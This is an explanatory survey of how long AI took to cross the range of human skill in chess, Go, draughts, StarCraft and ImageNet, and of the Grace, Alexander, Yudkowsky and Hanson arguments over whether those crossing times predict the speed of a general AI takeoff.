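# Whether the speed of AI progress in narrow domains predicts the pace of general AI capability

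## Narrow domains, the human range and takeoff speed

Forecasters use the speed at which artificial intelligence (AI) has mastered single tasks as one kind of evidence for how fast AI in general will improve. That speed has varied. Chess programs reached the level of a human beginner in the 1950s and overtook the best human player about half a century later, whereas programs that name the objects in photographs went from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one in about three years. Forecasters disagree about whether this record helps predict how long AI will take to go from ordinary to outstanding human ability in general intelligence.

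### Narrow and general AI

A narrow domain is a bounded task, or family of tasks, with its own measure of performance. Narrow AI performs well in one such domain and may be useless outside it. Chess is the usual example. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites Deep Blue, which beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, as an early case of superhuman performance at a single task. Deep Blue could not have played draughts or translated a sentence.

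General capability is performance across a wide range of domains. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as requiring both breadth (versatility) and depth (proficiency). Google DeepMind's 2023 Levels of AGI framework treats the two separately. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), the framework grades depth against skilled adults, with thresholds at the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles, and sorts breadth into two classes, narrow and general. The version of the framework's table in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) lists Deep Blue and the Go program AlphaGo as narrow systems at the 99th-percentile level. *Defining AI Agents* also reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to the two-way split and prefer five degrees of generality.

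Where human-level general AI begins depends partly on how it is defined. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) use "AGI" for a system at the median human level on most cognitive tasks, and "artificial superintelligence" for one that outperforms large groups of experts on virtually all tasks. AlphaGo is not superintelligent by this definition because it only plays Go. They also expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many things, since current models already are. A general system therefore does not sit at one point on a human scale, as a chess program does. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose a profile that gives the percentage of a human sample the system outperforms on each of ten mental faculties, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition. Researchers disagree about how to combine many domains into one level,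 and whether to do so at all.

### The human range and crossing time

The human range in a domain is the span of performance from a beginner to the best human. In chess, Elo ratings, which are based on game results, measure this range. The gap between two players' ratings predicts how they will score against each other. A player rated 200 points higher should score about 75% of the possible points in their games, and one rated 400 points higher about 91%. In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), AI Impacts, a research group that collects historical evidence on AI progress, puts a beginner at about 800, an average player at 1500 and the top of the range at 2882, Magnus Carlsen's peak rating in 2014.

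Crossing time is the calendar time AI takes to go from the bottom of that range to the top. It starts when some program first plays at beginner level and ends when some program, usually a quite different one, passes the best human. *How broad is the human cognitive spectrum*, a discussion post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses the same measure. It explicitly excludes the hours a single program spends teaching itself a game, because other programs had reached beginner level decades earlier.

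AI Impacts estimates that chess programs took about 49 years to cross the range of human skill, from 1957 to 2006. The first complete chess program dates from around 1957, and a chart by the roboticist Hans Moravec shows a machine rated about 800 in that year, though AI Impacts could not trace his source. In 2006, the program Rybka 1.2 was rated 2902 on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list, above Kasparov's peak of 2851, the highest rating any human had reached by then. Ending the period with Deep Blue's match victory in 1997 would shorten it to 40 years, but winning a match does not establish a higher rating.

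The programs kept improving at much the same pace after that. By July 2020 the best of them had a rating of 3558, a gain of about 47 points a year since Rybka, compared with an average of about 43 a year during the rise from 800. Human and computer ratings are only roughly comparable, but if we take them at face value, Rybka would be expected to score about 57 points in 100 games against Kasparov at his peak, and the 2020 program about 98 against Carlsen at his.

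AI Impacts has made similar estimates for other domains:

| Domain | Start | End | Crossing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Program at about Elo 800, 1957 | Program rated above every human, 2006 | About 49 years (about four decades in an earlier estimate) |
| Go | Programs better than beginners, before 1987 | AlphaGo beats the top-ranked player, 2017 | Over 30 years |
| English draughts | Arthur Samuel's program, about 1956, or 1961 at the latest | Chinook draws six games with the world champion, 1994 | About 38 years, at least 33 |
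| Backgammon | None stated | None stated | About two decades |
| StarCraft | Bots able to beat a new player, 1998 | AlphaStar beats a strong professional, 2018 | About 20 years |
| ImageNet image classification | Better than the median of five untrained people, 2012 | Better than one trained annotator, 2015 | 3 years |

The start and end points are less certain than the table suggests. In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, Katja Grace (2020) could only make informed guesses about the early years, because Go programs seldom entered human tournaments and so had no ratings. Programs were past beginner level by 1987, but nobody has established by how long, which is why the figure is "over 30 years". The starting point for draughts is also uncertain. Samuel's program appeared on television in 1956, and part of the evidence in AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range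 in English draughts* that it played at beginner level is a report that IBM's share price rose fifteen points when shareholders saw it. The end point is 1994, when Chinook took the title without beating the champion, Marion Tinsley, who fell ill and withdrew after six draws.

The only source for backgammon is a remark by Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, that progress took about two decades, compared with about four for chess. She gave no dates for backgammon.

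In *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, Rick Korzekwa (2020) estimates that AI took about 21 years to cross the human range in StarCraft, a video game in which players command armies in real time, although his dates, 1998 and 2018, are 20 years apart. He based the start date on private conversations with people who write bots for the original game, but AlphaStar, the AI that set the end date, played its sequel, StarCraft II. AlphaStar's opponent was a professional who had finished around 13th in that year's standings, so the end date marks a high professional level, not the level of the best human. Whether AlphaStar reached even that level depends on the rules, since it compares less well with people if it may not issue commands faster than a person can.

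ImageNet is the outlier, and the definitions matter most there. It is a large collection of labelled photographs; a person or program gets five guesses at each picture's category and is right if one of them is correct. For AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), Korzekwa and a few friends tried the task, and their median error rate of 19% marks the bottom of the range. The network AlexNet beat that in 2012 with 15.3%. The top of the range is the 5.1% error rate of a single annotator who had practised on the categories, and a network with an error rate of 4.5% passed it in 2015. Nobody competes at ImageNet for a living, so there is no equivalent of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen to measure against, and the three years probably cover a narrower range of skill than the 49 years in chess. Image classifiers had also existed for over 14 years before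 they reached the bottom of the range.

A separate project, *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, gives different dates for the same contest. It treats the trained annotator as average, and defines a beginner as making about twice as many errors as the annotator and "superhuman" as making half as many. By these definitions, AI reached beginner level in 2013, average in 2015 and superhuman in 2017, which is four years in total. The other project's total is close to this, but it places the annotator at the top of the human range.

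Some domains have no beginner stage to time. The first automated system for diagnosing diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that doctors detect from images of the retina, dates from 1996 and was already just below expert level. Johnson's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* gives about ten years for the remaining distance, though the systems at either end date from 1996 and 2016. On the quiz show Jeopardy!, according to AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence*, AI took two or three years to go from the lower end of champion level to beating the best champion. AI Impacts guesses that the time from beginner level would be a decade or more.

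The crossing times for chess, Go and draughts are fairly robust to these problems, since each would still be two decades or more if either the start or end date moved by ten years. A crossing time of a few years is less reliable, because a late start date or an early end date can produce one by itself.

### Takeoff speed

Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level, or economically important, to far beyond human ability. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) interprets these durations as the time from human-level AI to superintelligent AI. The chess equivalent would be the time it takes AI to go from an average player's rating of 1500 to a rating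 somewhere in the 3000s.

Other writers put the start and finish elsewhere, and AI Impacts notes that the criteria for saying a takeoff has happened are generally ambiguous. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Tom Davidson, in a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, measures the time from when AI can automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it can automate all of them. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, starts from an AI that fully automates software engineering and ends at one that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) reports that the group puts this period at 1.5 years if developers go at full speed. Because these definitions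 differ, two forecasters who expect the same course of events could still give different takeoff speeds.

The time general AI takes to cross the human range therefore overlaps with takeoff speed but is not identical to it. Most of Davidson's interval lies inside the human range, while Bostrom's begins there and continues well past the top. If general AI crosses the range slowly, a takeoff in Davidson's sense is likely to be slow too, but progress beyond the level of the best human could still be fast.

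The time AI takes to go from ordinary to outstanding human ability in general matters because people can use it to notice what is happening and respond. *How broad is the human cognitive spectrum* describes this period as the interval between AI capable enough to matter economically and AI capable enough to be an existential danger. During it, developers can try out safety methods on systems that resemble the dangerous ones, find out where the methods fail, and fix them. Scott Alexander's Slate Star Codex essay *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) illustrates the alternative with an AI that reaches the level of an average person on January 1st, 2040 and Einstein's level on January 2nd, which would leave people too little time to do much.

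A long interval is also of little use to people who cannot see it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes a scenario in which capability rises quickly inside laboratories while the wider economy adopts it slowly, so outsiders learn of the gains only when a developer decides to deploy a system.

General AI will cross the human range only once, and an estimate of how long that will take is most useful before it happens. Narrow domains are a useful place to look for evidence because AI has already crossed the human range in many of them, and the dates are known. Grace inferred from them in 2015 that general AI would also take some time to cross. Narrow crossings may instead predict a fast general one, if the domains where AI crossed quickly are the better guide. Or they may not predict the speed of a general crossing at all. AI Impacts leaned toward this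 last view in *The range of human intelligence*, where it cautioned that little follows about the pace of AI until we know why people differ so much in performance.

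## The argument from slow narrow crossings to a slow general one

Grace's inference was a reply to the view that all human minds sit close together on any sensible scale of intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, gave the best-known version in *My Childhood Role Model* (2008). He observed that people usually picture intelligence as a scale from the village idiot to Einstein. He drew a much longer scale, with a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near the left end and a long empty stretch to the right. He argued that the two men have nearly the same brain. Both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and he attributed the difference between them to minor genetic "engine tweaks", far smaller than the difference in design between human and chimpanzee brains. When the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the drawing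 in 2006, he told Yudkowsky that Einstein should be far to the right.

That essay makes no forecast about dates. Even if two brains are close in design, AI could take decades to get from the level of one to the level of the other, unless the work of building an AI grows in proportion to the distance between designs. Yudkowsky did draw a conclusion about speed in another passage, which the encyclopedia entry *Eliezer Yudkowsky* quotes. He wrote that AI might make "an apparently sharp jump in intelligence" because people mistake two neighbouring points for the ends of the scale. In 2025 he conceded that he had underestimated the distance between those points.

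Scott Alexander at first thought the history of AI supported Yudkowsky, citing Go in his *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016). In 1997 the best Go program won a prize for beating an eleven-year-old who had given it an eleven-stone handicap. As late as September 2015 no program had beaten a professional in a fair game, but six months later AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. By 2017 Alexander had changed his mind, writing on Slate Star Codex that Grace's data had persuaded him that AI usually moves through the range of human ability slowly.

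### Grace's premises

Grace argued informally, in a short blog post, but her reasoning breaks down into three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI has mostly crossed the human range slowly in narrow domains, often over decades.
2. If general ability combines many narrow skills, each improving gradually and each crossing at a different time, it probably will not change much faster than the skills do.
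3. There is no clear reason why a more general method should progress faster than narrow AI.

Therefore general AI will take some time to go from being able to do the lowest-paid work to being at least as competent as an AI researcher.

The second premise covers a general AI that people assemble from separate skills, and the third covers one that rests on a single general method. The conclusion is modest because "some time" could mean five years or fifty, and Grace gave no figure. Her argument is a much better answer to someone who expects AI to go from average human ability to Einstein's overnight than to someone who expects it to take three years.

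### Whether narrow crossings have been slow

The best evidence for the first premise comes from board games. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, found that chess programs gained around fifty Elo points a year over four decades, and that Go programs gained about one stone of handicap a year over three decades. Progress was fairly smooth in both. *On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society* (2012) uses chess ratings compiled by Luke Muehlhauser, which rise in almost a straight line from about 1500 in the mid-1960s to an estimated 3200 in 2011, or some 38 points a year. At such rates, a program takes four or five decades to gain the roughly 2,050 points that separate a beginner from Kasparov. Alexander's six months in Go covered only the last stretch, from professional to champion level.

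Chess fits Yudkowsky's drawing badly in another way. If the human range is a narrow band, AI should spend a long time below it and a short time inside it. Chess programs spent hardly any time below it, because the first complete program already played at about beginner level. ImageNet fits the drawing better, because AI took a long time to reach the human range and then crossed it quickly.

People with similar brains can still differ widely in performance. AI Impacts points out that runners' bodies also have nearly identical designs, yet the fastest people run a mile about four times as fast as mediocre runners. The same page cites a 1957 study by William Shockley, in which the most productive researchers in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive. In one year of the Putnam mathematics competition, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored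 100. Training may explain much of these gaps, as AI Impacts admits. But because a crossing time measures performance, the gaps still weaken the argument that similar brains imply a narrow human range.

There was less evidence outside games. Grace had the impression that machine translation and self-driving cars were moving gradually through the human range, but she gave no dates. AI Impacts adds an estimate by the roboticist Aaron Dollar that robotic grasping had covered less than one percent of the distance to human level in twenty years. This is slow progress toward the human range, and we can't infer from it how long the crossing will take once it begins.

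Grace acknowledged that AI's crossings in arithmetic, some narrow perceptual tasks and easy board games took years rather than decades, but she regarded these problems as particularly easy or narrow. She also conceded that her best cases might be the unusual ones. Programs play chess, Go, poker and backgammon with different algorithms, but the problems are similar enough that all four could be exceptions together. Slow crossings in these games are therefore weaker evidence than four in unrelated fields would be.

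### From narrow skills to a general method

The second premise depends mainly on the timing of the crossings. AI reached the top at draughts, chess and Go roughly a decade apart, so a general ability made up of those three games would have improved in stages over decades. How far this holds for general ability depends on how one combines the skills, which is a mathematical question for a later section. The premise also assumes that the skills will keep crossing at different times. It would fail if a single advance improved most of them at once, as a general method might.

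That makes the third premise important, and Grace offered little support for it. She wrote only that it "isn't clear" that a general method should be faster, which leaves the burden of proof with those who say it would be. But AI Impacts warns that past crossings are a poorer guide if AI starts to improve in a substantially different way, such as by redesigning itself. Grace had made a similar point in her 2013 report, where she wrote that research might speed up after human-level AI because superhuman systems would be more productive researchers than people and the technology would attract far more investment.

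Her later argument avoids part of this difficulty by considering progress only up to the level of a human AI researcher. Until AI reaches that level, human researchers do much of the work, as they did for chess. But even before then, AI can take over parts of the research and investors can start spending more, both of which would shorten the crossing.

### Hardware

Grace raised the possibility that faster computers had driven most of the progress in chess and Go, while general AI would depend on better algorithms or more training data. If so, the pace of progress in these games might not predict the pace of progress in general AI. She had earlier estimated, from very noisy data, that hardware accounted for about half of the progress in each game.

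Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, found a larger share for chess. Across programs from 1957 to 2019, computing power explained 88% of the variation in chess strength, and a tenfold increase went with a gain of 242 Elo points. The Deep Blue team had used a similar figure, 200 points, to plan its hardware. In Go, a tenfold increase went with a gain of 246 points. Algorithms improved over the same decades, however, so some of the gains attributed to hardware may have come from software.

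A direct test in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* separates the two better. The 2013 version of Stockfish ran with eight times as much computing power, the amount a similar budget would have bought in 2021. The extra computing power closed 30% to 50% of the gap to the 2021 version, depending on how the gap is measured. The test covers only eight years, all of them after programs had surpassed the best human players, but its result is closer to Grace's figure of half than to 88%.

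The number of years a crossing takes depends on how fast the inputs grow as well as on how hard the task is. At 242 rating points for each tenfold increase in computing power, going from beginner to Kasparov takes about eight and a half tenfold increases. Thompson and colleagues found that the computing power behind chess programs grew by 38% a year. At that rate, the climb would take about 60 years through hardware alone. If computing power had grown tenfold every year, it would have taken less than nine. The four or five decades that chess took therefore depended partly on how fast people added computing power, and a forecaster who applies that figure to general AI has to make an assumption about how fast its inputs will grow.

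### Whether brains gain more from scale

Grace's other exception concerns how much a mind gains from being bigger. She wrote that chess programs gain 30 to 60 Elo points from each doubling of hardware, whereas a very rough calculation suggests that people would gain something like 300 from a doubling of brain size. Other estimates for programs are similar. According to *The New Chess World Champion* (2014), experts had once put the gain at 50 points per doubling, but by 2014 their estimate was closer to 30. The figure from Thompson and colleagues is about 73.

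The 300 comes from a chain of estimates. Among people, the correlation between brain size and intelligence is about one third. One standard deviation of brain size is about 10% of brain size, so a doubling is about seven standard deviations on a logarithmic scale. A third of seven is a little over two, so a brain twice the size should go with intelligence about two standard deviations higher. To convert that difference into chess points, Grace took the figure of 300 from Levitt's book *Genius in Chess*. She called the figure unjustified, but noted that it is what one would expect if intelligence accounted for half of the variation in chess skill, since one standard deviation of chess skill is itself about 300 points.

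Each step in the calculation is weak. A correlation between brain size and intelligence does not show that the extra tissue causes the extra intelligence. The correlation also comes from people whose brains differ by tens of percent, and the calculation extrapolates it to a doubling. "Half of the variation" is ambiguous, and if it means half the variance, as statisticians usually intend, the answer comes to more than 400 points. A gap of 300 Elo points also need not reflect the same difference in intelligence at the bottom of the scale as at the top. This is a problem for a figure for points per doubling but not for crossing times, because stretching the scale does not change the dates when a crossing starts and ends. Grace herself called the correlations problematic but suggestive.

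Suppose the figure of 300 points per doubling is right anyway. The human range in chess would then be about seven doublings wide, compared with 34 to 68 at 30 to 60 points per doubling. If hardware doubled every two years, seven doublings would take 14 years, which is fast for chess but far longer than a day. But a developer that could run its system on a hundred times as many chips would get nearly seven doublings at once, without waiting for better hardware, and would cross almost the whole range. The same increase would give an ordinary chess program only 200 to 400 points. Grace's conclusion therefore depends heavily on whether general AI scales more like a brain or more like a chess program, which she considered an open question in 2015.

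### Alexander's explanations

Alexander still found Yudkowsky's drawing compelling, and in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* he looked for an explanation that fit both the drawing and Grace's data.

AI Impacts offered one possible explanation for how people could differ widely in ability while sharing one design. Harmful mutations enter the human population in every generation, and natural selection removes them only gradually, so people carry different numbers of them. Similarly, breaking a random part can make a machine much worse, but an engineer can't infer much from that about how hard the machine would be to improve. Alexander thought this didn't address the main puzzle, because the gap between a mouse and an average person still seemed immensely larger than the gap between an average person and Einstein.

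Alexander also considered whether the brain is the wrong machine for chess. He imagined a child whose parents have locked her powerful gaming computer so that it runs only Minecraft. If she needs a calculator, she has to build it out of Minecraft blocks, and it will be very slow however fast the computer is. Bad chess players may be in her position, playing about as badly as anyone can, while strong players have found a way to use more of the brain's power. A remark in Yudkowsky's own essay, about how much effort the brain needs to multiply two three-digit numbers, gives this some support. If the explanation is right, AI should cross the human range slowly in unnatural tasks like chess and quickly in tasks the brain evolved for. ImageNet's three years fit that, because brains are good at recognising objects. Driving did not seem to fit, because it draws on the same natural abilities, yet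 Alexander's impression was that self-driving cars had been stuck for a while between the worst human drivers and the best.

AI might also never be at a human level in any one skill. A self-driving car could have superhuman reflexes but handle ice and stray animals badly, so its average performance would fall in the human range. People were still better than computers at some parts of chess long after Deep Blue's victory. Alexander agreed that this happens, but was surprised that the average lands in the human range so often.

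Alexander thought the best explanation of the data was that Yudkowsky's drawing is wrong. Humans may be so far beyond other animals that they can differ enormously from one another. He invented a scale on which a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. An AI that improved steadily along this scale would spend most of its time in the human range, in common sense and political skill as much as in chess. But evolution produced the human part of the scale quickly, which suggests that intelligence is easy to increase once the basic design exists. He compared intelligence to the hydrogen bomb, which was hard to invent but easy to enlarge. This idea is close to Grace's worry about brains and scale, and it would make a slow crossing in chess a poor guide to general AI. Alexander admitted that it did not match the AI of the time, when improving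 a chess engine still took a lot of work.

### Which contests people choose to watch

Several readers replied that the pattern Alexander was trying to explain was a selection effect. One, alexsloat, pointed out that people compare humans with machines only where both have a plausible chance, so nobody holds a contest in compiling spreadsheets or in political glad-handing. Kaj Sotala gave the example of arithmetic, where machines overtook the people once employed as "computers" so quickly that nobody graphed the crossing. Sotala doubted that anyone could correct for this by sampling tasks at random, because there is no accepted definition of a task.

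Another reader, Eponymous, answered that this explains why AI is near human level on the tasks people choose to compare, but not why it takes so long to cross the human range on them. Alexsloat agreed. But selection can still affect the length of the crossings in the record, as a further comment noted. If crossings begin at a steady rate, a forty-year crossing is ten times as likely to be under way at any given moment as a four-year one, so people who look for contests between humans and machines will mostly find slow ones.

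Chess is less open to this objection than most tasks. Claude Shannon published his paper on programming a computer to play chess in 1950, and around the same time Alan Turing wrote an algorithm that someone had to work through by hand, at 15 to 30 minutes a move. Machines were then far worse than good human players, so a close contest was not the reason early researchers chose chess. In her 2013 report, Grace recommended giving more weight to problems that people had singled out early, for this kind of reason. She also described a bias in the other direction, in which easily measured qualities may improve faster than vaguer ones, especially when researchers use the measurements to guide their work. If general ability depends on the vaguer qualities, the general crossing could take longer than the crossings in games did.

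One of the readers, D.O., proposed a different reason why chess programs had stayed in the human range for so long. Programmers had taught them to think like people, using decent human players' knowledge of which pieces and positions were valuable. D.O. suggested that a program that judged positions in a way no human does might have stayed hopeless for a very long time and then suddenly overtaken the best players.

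## The opposite argument from AlphaGo Zero

In October 2017 the AI company DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that had taught itself which moves and positions are good. Yudkowsky took it as evidence that general AI could improve very quickly. Grace had drawn the opposite lesson from games two years earlier. The economist Robin Hanson, who had been arguing with Yudkowsky about this since 2008, thought AlphaGo Zero showed very little.

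### How AlphaGo Zero learned

The version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol in 2016 had trained partly on records of human games. It used one neural network to propose moves and another to judge who was winning. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues replaced the pair with a single network that starts with random settings. For any position, this network gives each move a probability, p, and predicts the result as a value, v, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.

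Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations. Each simulation follows the moves that have done best so far, with a bonus for moves that the network rates highly but the search has seldom tried. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program averages the result into the scores of the moves that led there. Good moves collect more visits, so the program uses the visit counts to produce a new set of move probabilities, π. These are usually much better than the network's initial probabilities, because looking ahead exposes mistakes.

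At the end of the game, the rules determine the winner, z. The program then adjusts the network to move p closer to π and v closer to z. It does this by minimising (z − v)² − Σ π log p, where the sum runs over the possible moves, plus a small penalty for large weights. The better network guides a better search, which produces better games to train on. In *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) describe each round as a small improvement on the one before.

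After three hours of training, the program played like a human beginner, greedily capturing stones. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee, and after 72 hours it beat that version by 100 games to 0. A larger network, trained for 40 days, won 89 games out of 100 against AlphaGo Master, which had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human experts' moves. That network was better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught program was beating it within a day.

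The three days are how long AlphaGo Zero trained, not how long AI took to cross the range of human skill at Go, and they depend on how much hardware DeepMind used. At 0.4 seconds a move and roughly 200 moves a game, the 4.9 million training games would take about 12 years to play one after another, so DeepMind must have run around 1,500 games at once.

### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky and Hanson had been debating what Yudkowsky called "FOOM", in which one AI system leaves everything else far behind within weeks or even hours. According to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 essay that scores their predictions, both men expected an economy with machine intelligence to grow very fast, but they disagreed about whether a single system could pull away from the rest. Hanson thought this unlikely because he believed ability depends mostly on accumulated knowledge and many specialised parts,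 which a whole economy of firms would have to supply.

Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, argued that progress in Go would have looked different if Hanson were right. People had built up knowledge of the game over centuries, yet DeepMind discarded all of it and the program got stronger. A simple design with no hand-made parts for Go beat more complicated ones, and it came from one laboratory rather than a market of specialist suppliers. In about two years, Go programs went from never coming close to beating a professional to being far better than any human. Yudkowsky had expected sudden gains to come mainly from AI that improves its own design. AlphaGo Zero did not do that, so he concluded that something that looks like FOOM can happen without self-improvement.

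Yudkowsky granted that AlphaGo Zero was not a general AI, and that Go is a closed system in which a program can learn by playing itself. But he thought this left Hanson with the awkward assumption that the real world is full of facts that an AI can't learn quickly, however fast it thinks, even though people learn them from each other. Yudkowsky called this a "world-wrecking assumption", because he thought the world would end if it was false, and he wanted people to watch for evidence against it. He also admitted that he had lost money betting against the speed of AlphaGo's progress.

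DeepMind's Elo ratings support Yudkowsky's point about design better than his point about knowledge. The version that beat Lee was rated 3,739. AlphaGo Master, which used the new design and training method but kept the human games and hand-made features, was rated 4,858. AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185 without them, so more than three quarters of the gain came with human knowledge still in use. In a separate test, Silver and colleagues found that merging the two networks into one and switching to a newer type of network each added about 600 points. Human knowledge of Go turned out to be unnecessary, but that doesn't make it "crap", as Yudkowsky called it, because AlphaGo Zero rediscovered much of it, including standard corner sequences that professionals play.

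In a 2021 discussion of AI forecasting with Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano questioned how sudden the progress had been. He estimated that the first AlphaGo was only slightly ahead of the old trend of about one stone a year. AlphaGo Zero, however, was about 3,200 Elo points above the best program of 2012, or 16 years of progress in five at the old rate of about 200 points a year. Christiano thought better hardware and inflated ratings explained some of this, but his best guess was still that DeepMind had got about ten years ahead of the trend.

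His explanation was that hardly anyone had invested in Go before, so a well-funded team could make up a lot of ground quickly. He argued that big jumps become rarer as a technology grows more important and more people work on it, so he expected progress toward general AI to resemble progress in an established industry, such as semiconductors. Yudkowsky thought general AI might be more like the Wright brothers' aeroplane, a single invention that works once someone has all the parts right.

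If Christiano is right, a fast crossing in a neglected game is weak evidence about a field in which companies are investing heavily. But his point is about jumps above the trend, and heavy investment can also make the trend steeper.

### Hanson's reply

Hanson agreed that AI had often progressed rapidly in particular domains, but he thought progress averaged over all domains had been slow. He had estimated that human-level AI might take centuries at past rates. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he said it was at least a century away and unlikely to arrive without much warning.

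Hanson also pointed out that computer science already had many simple, general tools that outperform people at tasks in many fields. Computers sort lists far better than people do, and linear regression often makes better predictions. AlphaGo Zero added one more tool, and he doubted that it was the last one needed for general AI, or even close to the last. In his experience, software that does many different things combines simple tools in such complicated ways that managing the complexity becomes the main problem. A clever design can matter a lot to one tool but make little difference to such a system.

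Hanson later compared AlphaGo Zero to a big earthquake. One big earthquake should not change our estimate of how often they happen by much, since we should expect one every so often, and each day without one is slight evidence that they are less frequent. This is a fair warning against generalising from one impressive result, but a less convincing reason to ignore what kind of result it was. As one reader replied, earlier Go programs had needed a complicated mix of parts, and DeepMind had improved performance by removing some. Another reader thought AlphaGo Zero was more like a third or fourth piece of evidence than a first, because similar neural networks had already done well at recognising images and playing Atari games.

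Other readers asked what was general about AlphaGo Zero. The trained network plays only Go. The training procedure is more general because it can be applied to other games, but each game needs its own training run. On this view, AlphaGo Zero is evidence for a tool that can learn many tasks one at a time, but not yet for a system that can do many tasks at once. One commenter under Yudkowsky's post doubted that the method would suit chess, but within two months DeepMind's AlphaZero used it to beat a leading chess program.

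Another objection is that AlphaGo Zero's ability to do without human knowledge may not carry over from Go to general AI. A Go program can work out everything it needs from the board and the rules. But as a commenter on Yudkowsky's post observed, people who have never been to China can't deduce facts about it from their own experience and have to rely on what others say and write. A general AI would be in the same position.

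Readers also tried to compare how efficiently AlphaGo Zero and people learn. One guessed that humanity has played about five trillion games of Go, roughly a million times as many as AlphaGo Zero played in its three-day run. Players replied that the number of games matters little, since people learn mostly by solving problems and analysing positions. The same reader estimated that a serious player plays about 44,000 games in a lifetime, so AlphaGo Zero needed over a hundred times as many games as one person plays, although that person also has teachers and books.

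### What would change their minds

In *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI: Racing Toward the Brink”* (2018), an interview published by MIRI, the research institute he co-founded, Yudkowsky gave substantial probability to general AI becoming far more powerful within a year. He complained that Hanson could dismiss any result by saying that the systems were still narrow and that things would change once they became general, and he asked what would change Hanson's mind "short of the world actually ending".

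Hanson had already suggested that the best evidence would come from the strongest broad systems and how complex they turned out to be. After the interview, he added that two big advances in a row would count for more than one. He also proposed looking at citations. In most fields, the distribution of citations among papers follows nearly the same curve once each paper's count is divided by the field's average. If progress in machine learning came in unusually large jumps, Hanson expected a few papers to take an unusually large share of the citations. He recognised, however, that citations might reflect a paper's rank within its field rather than the size of its advance.

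Yudkowsky was less specific about what would count against his own view. In his post, he told readers to watch for evidence against Hanson's assumption, but he named no result that would support it. In 2021, Christiano similarly complained that Yudkowsky didn't seem to have any short-term predictions about how AI would differ from other technologies. But Yudkowsky told Richard Ngo in a discussion that year that events like AlphaZero had shifted his views a lot.

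### How later models fit

Large language models are evidence against Hanson by his own test, because they are the broadest AI systems anyone has built and their basic design is simple. In 2020, Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster, commented under Yudkowsky's post that much of its argument about AlphaGo Zero also applied to OpenAI's language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. One standard design with a lot of computing power beat many specialised algorithms, and it improved substantially when OpenAI made it bigger. Hanson acknowledged in *Foom Update* (2022) that recent systems with relatively simple designs performed impressively on a wide range of tasks. He considered this only weak evidence about advanced general AI, which he still thought was a long way off.

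Yudkowsky has since said that GPT-3 was simpler and more general than even he had argued for. But *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* finds no clear prediction of this in the original debate, only the related claim that a few deep insights separate today's AI from human level. The essay says Yudkowsky clearly won the disagreement over Cyc, a huge database of hand-entered facts that Hanson had thought promising and Yudkowsky had thought nearly worthless.

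Later models support Hanson's position on accumulated human knowledge. AlphaGo Zero used no human games, whereas language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, which developers work hard to select. One commenter on the essay replied that relying on human writing may limit such models, and that training on self-generated data, as AlphaGo Zero did, could still take AI much further.

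The essay also favours Hanson on computing power. Yudkowsky had expected better algorithms to matter far more than hardware, and had once guessed that a 2008 desktop computer could run a mind about as smart as a human's. Below the essay, one commenter estimated that between 2012 and 2020 algorithms became 44 times as efficient, while the computing power used in the largest training runs grew more than 10,000-fold. Others replied that researchers needed new ideas to make use of the extra hardware, so the two figures don't show which mattered more.

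No single system has left all the others behind, either. Kokotajlo judged in 2021 that GPT-3 had been a year or two ahead of its rivals before they overtook it. *Foom Update* observes that the best models of 2022 were not much better than the second and third best. This counts against FOOM as Yudkowsky described it, but not against a fast general crossing, because several companies can improve quickly at the same time. Hanson's doubts about a runaway leader have held up much better than his estimate of centuries.

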